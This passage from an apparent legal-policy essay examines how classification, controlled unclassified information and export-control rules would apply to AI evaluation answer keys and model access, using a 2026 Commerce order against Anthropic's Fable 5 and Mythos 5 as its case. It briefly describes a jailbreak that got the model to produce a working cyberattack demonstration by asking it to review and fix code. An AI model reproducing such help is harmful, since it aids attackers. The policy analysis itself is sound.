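The government relied on this rule in 1979, when it asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In the column *'Born Classified'*, published that March, Goodale (1979) pointed out that under this theory the government did not have to prove that anyone had classified the information or taken it from an agency. The information only had to meet the Act's definition, and the publisher had to have the knowledge the Act required.

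In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin weighed national security against the constitutional doctrine that limits government bans on publication. He sided with the government and barred the magazine from publishing the article, fearing that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine asked him to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public, so the ban could not keep them from other countries, according to a later opinion from the same court. The government dropped its case after newspapers published the information, and no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

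If a language model correctly describes a bomb component, the transcript could therefore be secret from the moment the model writes it, even if nobody at the company knows the description is correct. A private evaluator who writes nuclear questions and answers takes the same risk. Congress could create a similar category for biology, but it would cover work that university virologists do every day. The *Progressive* case also suggests that such a law fails once several people can work out the secret independently.

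### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Agencies must mark it, store it securely and share it only for a lawful government purpose. Contractors that keep it on their own computers usually must meet a NIST security standard, but their staff do not need security clearances.

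The rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) cover information that a contractor creates or holds for an agency. They exclude information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. If a biosecurity firm writes sixty virology questions for the American testing centre, the contract can therefore require the firm to protect them as CUI, but the rules do not apply if it writes the same questions for OpenAI.

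Rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) would be much cheaper for a small evaluator to follow than classification rules, and an authority that approves evaluators could adopt the CUI rules as its basic security standard. But they would be too weak for the most dangerous answer keys, because a contractor that breaks them will usually lose money or contracts, while someone who leaks classified information can go to prison.

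### What export control covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

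The export rules define "technology" narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, information outside that definition is not subject to the rules. A list of prompts asking for harmful help would rarely meet the definition, but an answer key might if it explains how to produce a controlled toxin.

According to a Bureau of Industry and Security notice, the Biden administration added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule from 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal of 4E091, the entry for model weights.

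Weights that are subject to the rules but match no entry on the list fall into a general category called EAR99. Exporters can send most EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, unless the recipient is blacklisted or the intended use is prohibited. Under the ordinary rules, a developer could therefore probably send a helpful-only model to a laboratory in France without seeking approval. This is a serious gap, because losing weights would do more harm than losing anything else custodians hold.

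| Regime | Does it cover privately made material? | What the holder must do | What happens if the material becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | No, unless the government controls it or had it made | Admit only people with a clearance and a need to know | It stays classified until an official declassifies it |
| Atomic Energy Act | Yes, if it concerns nuclear weapons | Keep it from anyone without authorisation | It stays restricted until the Energy Department declassifies it |
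| CUI | Only if made or held for an agency | Mark it, store it securely and limit sharing | A leak does not end the duty to protect it |
| Export control | Yes, if it counts as controlled software or technology | Get a licence for certain transfers to foreigners | The controls usually end if the public can use it without restriction |

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the general and less restricted versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes his demand that Anthropic obtain "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country or foreign person. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The department threatened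 to prosecute Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials were reacting to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the government's side, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon", and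 that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had obtained one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

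If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak added almost no danger, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But the tests covered only the flaws described in Amazon's report, and an official could reasonably worry about what the technique might do with harder targets. The letter did not give the government's evidence, so outsiders could not resolve the dispute.

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. A source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) said more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with weaker safeguards came back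 first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

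Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the bureau to tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Mayer Brown accepts that the government's concern had some factual basis, but says nobody had used this regulation before to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

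Both powers apply to exports and transfers, but a person who asks Fable 5 a question never receives the model. Earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security favours Anthropic's customers on this point. Its opinion on cloud computing (2009) concluded that a company that only provides computing power is not exporting anything and does not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about people abroad who use software on an American server without downloading it.

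Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments against the government. First, when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. Second, the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model is probably not a controlled release just because someone could distill the model from its answers.

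Congress's work on a bill to grant this power suggests that it also thought the bureau lacked it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January for the bill, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted items. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

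The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers may be exports. Rozenshtein notes that if a model tells someone abroad how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, the answer itself may be "technology". In its 2014 opinion, the bureau accepted that cloud services might export technology even when they export no software. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough to stop the dangerous answers.

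That would be much easier to show for a helpful-only model, so a rule requiring a licence for foreign access to these models would have a better legal basis than the June order, especially if it covered only testing on weapons and cyberattacks.

Legion LegalTech, a customer whose developers work from Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later but did not concede the legal point. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which cites a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The government could therefore try the same legal theory again.

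### What this means for international testing

If answering a prompt counts as an export, structured access does not avoid export control. A tester in London would need a licence to query an American developer's unfiltered model, even though the weights never left California, and so would a French biologist working for an evaluator in Boston. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could also cover indirect use, such as when a company's internal software sends a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. An evaluator that uses such a model to grade transcripts would have to check who can start the grading program.

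Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so the order excluded one of the teams best placed to examine the jailbreak. An order of this kind could last longer than the 17 days for which the institute lost access in September, and a developer that ignored one could face prosecution.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not treat the June order as a deliberate attack on allies, and that it may reflect a genuine security concern or a disproportionate response to one. But an allied institute loses its access either way. Before a dispute begins, it could reduce the risk by getting a standing licence that names the institute, the kinds of model it may test and the security it must provide.

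A rule that covered only weights would affect far fewer people. Most evaluators would be exempt because they never handle the weights, but a developer's foreign engineers often do and would be covered. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

The June order was a poor fit for a public product because Anthropic could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in an evening. It would be workable for custody of an unfiltered model, since a developer can easily check six testers with named accounts. But nationality is a crude measure of risk, and checking it would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, an American with authorised access to anthrax. The second letter took a better approach by approving organisations and covering their foreign staff. An authority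 could approve evaluators in the same way and require them to vet each person, regardless of nationality.

Export law also has a rule based on what people do rather than where they come from. Americans need a licence to provide any service they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In its 2009 opinion, the bureau confirmed that this applies to cloud services even when nothing is exported, and that being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. So a developer that sees a customer using its model to plan a biological weapon cannot defend itself by arguing that the model's answers are not exports.

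### Publishing as a way out

Export controls generally do not apply to unclassified technology or software that anyone can get and pass on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists ways to qualify, including posting material on a public website and sending a dataset to a journal's reviewers, if the author intends to make the dataset public once the journal accepts it.

This exemption can reward the most dangerous choice. Suppose an American firm has an answer key that explains how to produce a controlled toxin. If the firm sends the key to one trusted colleague abroad, it may need a licence. Sharing the key with six approved evaluators who promise to keep it secret does not count as "publishing" it, so the firm may need licences for the foreign ones. But if the firm posts the whole key online, the export rules no longer apply. The flu researchers of 2011 were in the same position under export controls.

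The exemption works the same way for models. A developer can avoid export control by releasing a model's weights to everyone, but not by sharing them with a single foreign laboratory. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for Fable 5, because so many people had access to it. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic's customers could use the model but could not download it and pass it on.

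There are good reasons for the exemption for published information to be broad, since it protects free speech and ordinary science. But it doesn't cover some encryption software or files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Regulators could add an exception for the most dangerous answer keys, though it would be harder to defend in court than the one for gun files, because answer keys are written for people to read and so look more like scientific articles.

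The Atomic Energy Act still covers nuclear weapons information in an answer key that has been posted online, and a contract can still forbid publishing the key. But for privately written biology material, a contract may be the only obstacle to publication. An authority that funds hazardous test sets should therefore put limits on publication in the grant or contract before anyone starts writing.

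### Secrecy without review

Officials often classify too much because they may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but are rarely punished for marking a harmless document secret. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged over-classification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew. The same could happen with AI tests. A classified jailbreak would be hard to share with the engineers who have to fix it, because most of them do not have clearances.

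Secret orders also let officials avoid explaining themselves. The public learned the wording of the June letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Other developers need those answers to know whether their own models might face a similar order.

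S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told a House committee that other agencies did not review the order and were not required to. Kessler said the bureau had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, but that the staff who assess models work at the testing centre, elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also said that companies now know BIS has tools to limit their models if they do not follow the president's voluntary framework. The possibility of such limits makes the framework less than fully voluntary.

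Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Speed matters because an attacker with a working jailbreak could do a lot of damage while agencies debated what to do. But an urgent order can still be temporary and explained. A law could let the government suspend a model immediately but require officials to give the developer written evidence within days. The suspension would end after two weeks unless a judge with the right clearance extended it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

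### What custodians should copy

Custodians of AI material could adopt some practices from the secrecy system without its excesses. People may read a classified file only if they have a clearance and need the file for a particular task. An evaluator could similarly show a virologist only the ten of sixty answers that she has to check. Officials also mark individual paragraphs, so that readers know which parts are secret and can share the rest. An answer key marked this way could go to outside critics with only the dangerous lines removed. Each mark should have a review date. Secure facilities also log who opens their most sensitive files, which narrows the list of suspects after a leak and may discourage people from looking without a reason.

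Export law provides a model for penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* records that in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of chip-making equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed. In June, Bosch, which had reported itself and cooperated, agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of shipments to Huawei, or half their value. The cases differ in other ways, but a company that discovers a violation can see that it may pay much less if it reports it.

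Custodians need the same incentive to report leaks and escapes, but fines would have to be calculated differently. An answer key may have almost no market price, so a fine of twice its value would deter nobody. Penalties for a leak should depend on how dangerous the material is, how carelessly the custodian guarded it, and how quickly the custodian reported the loss.
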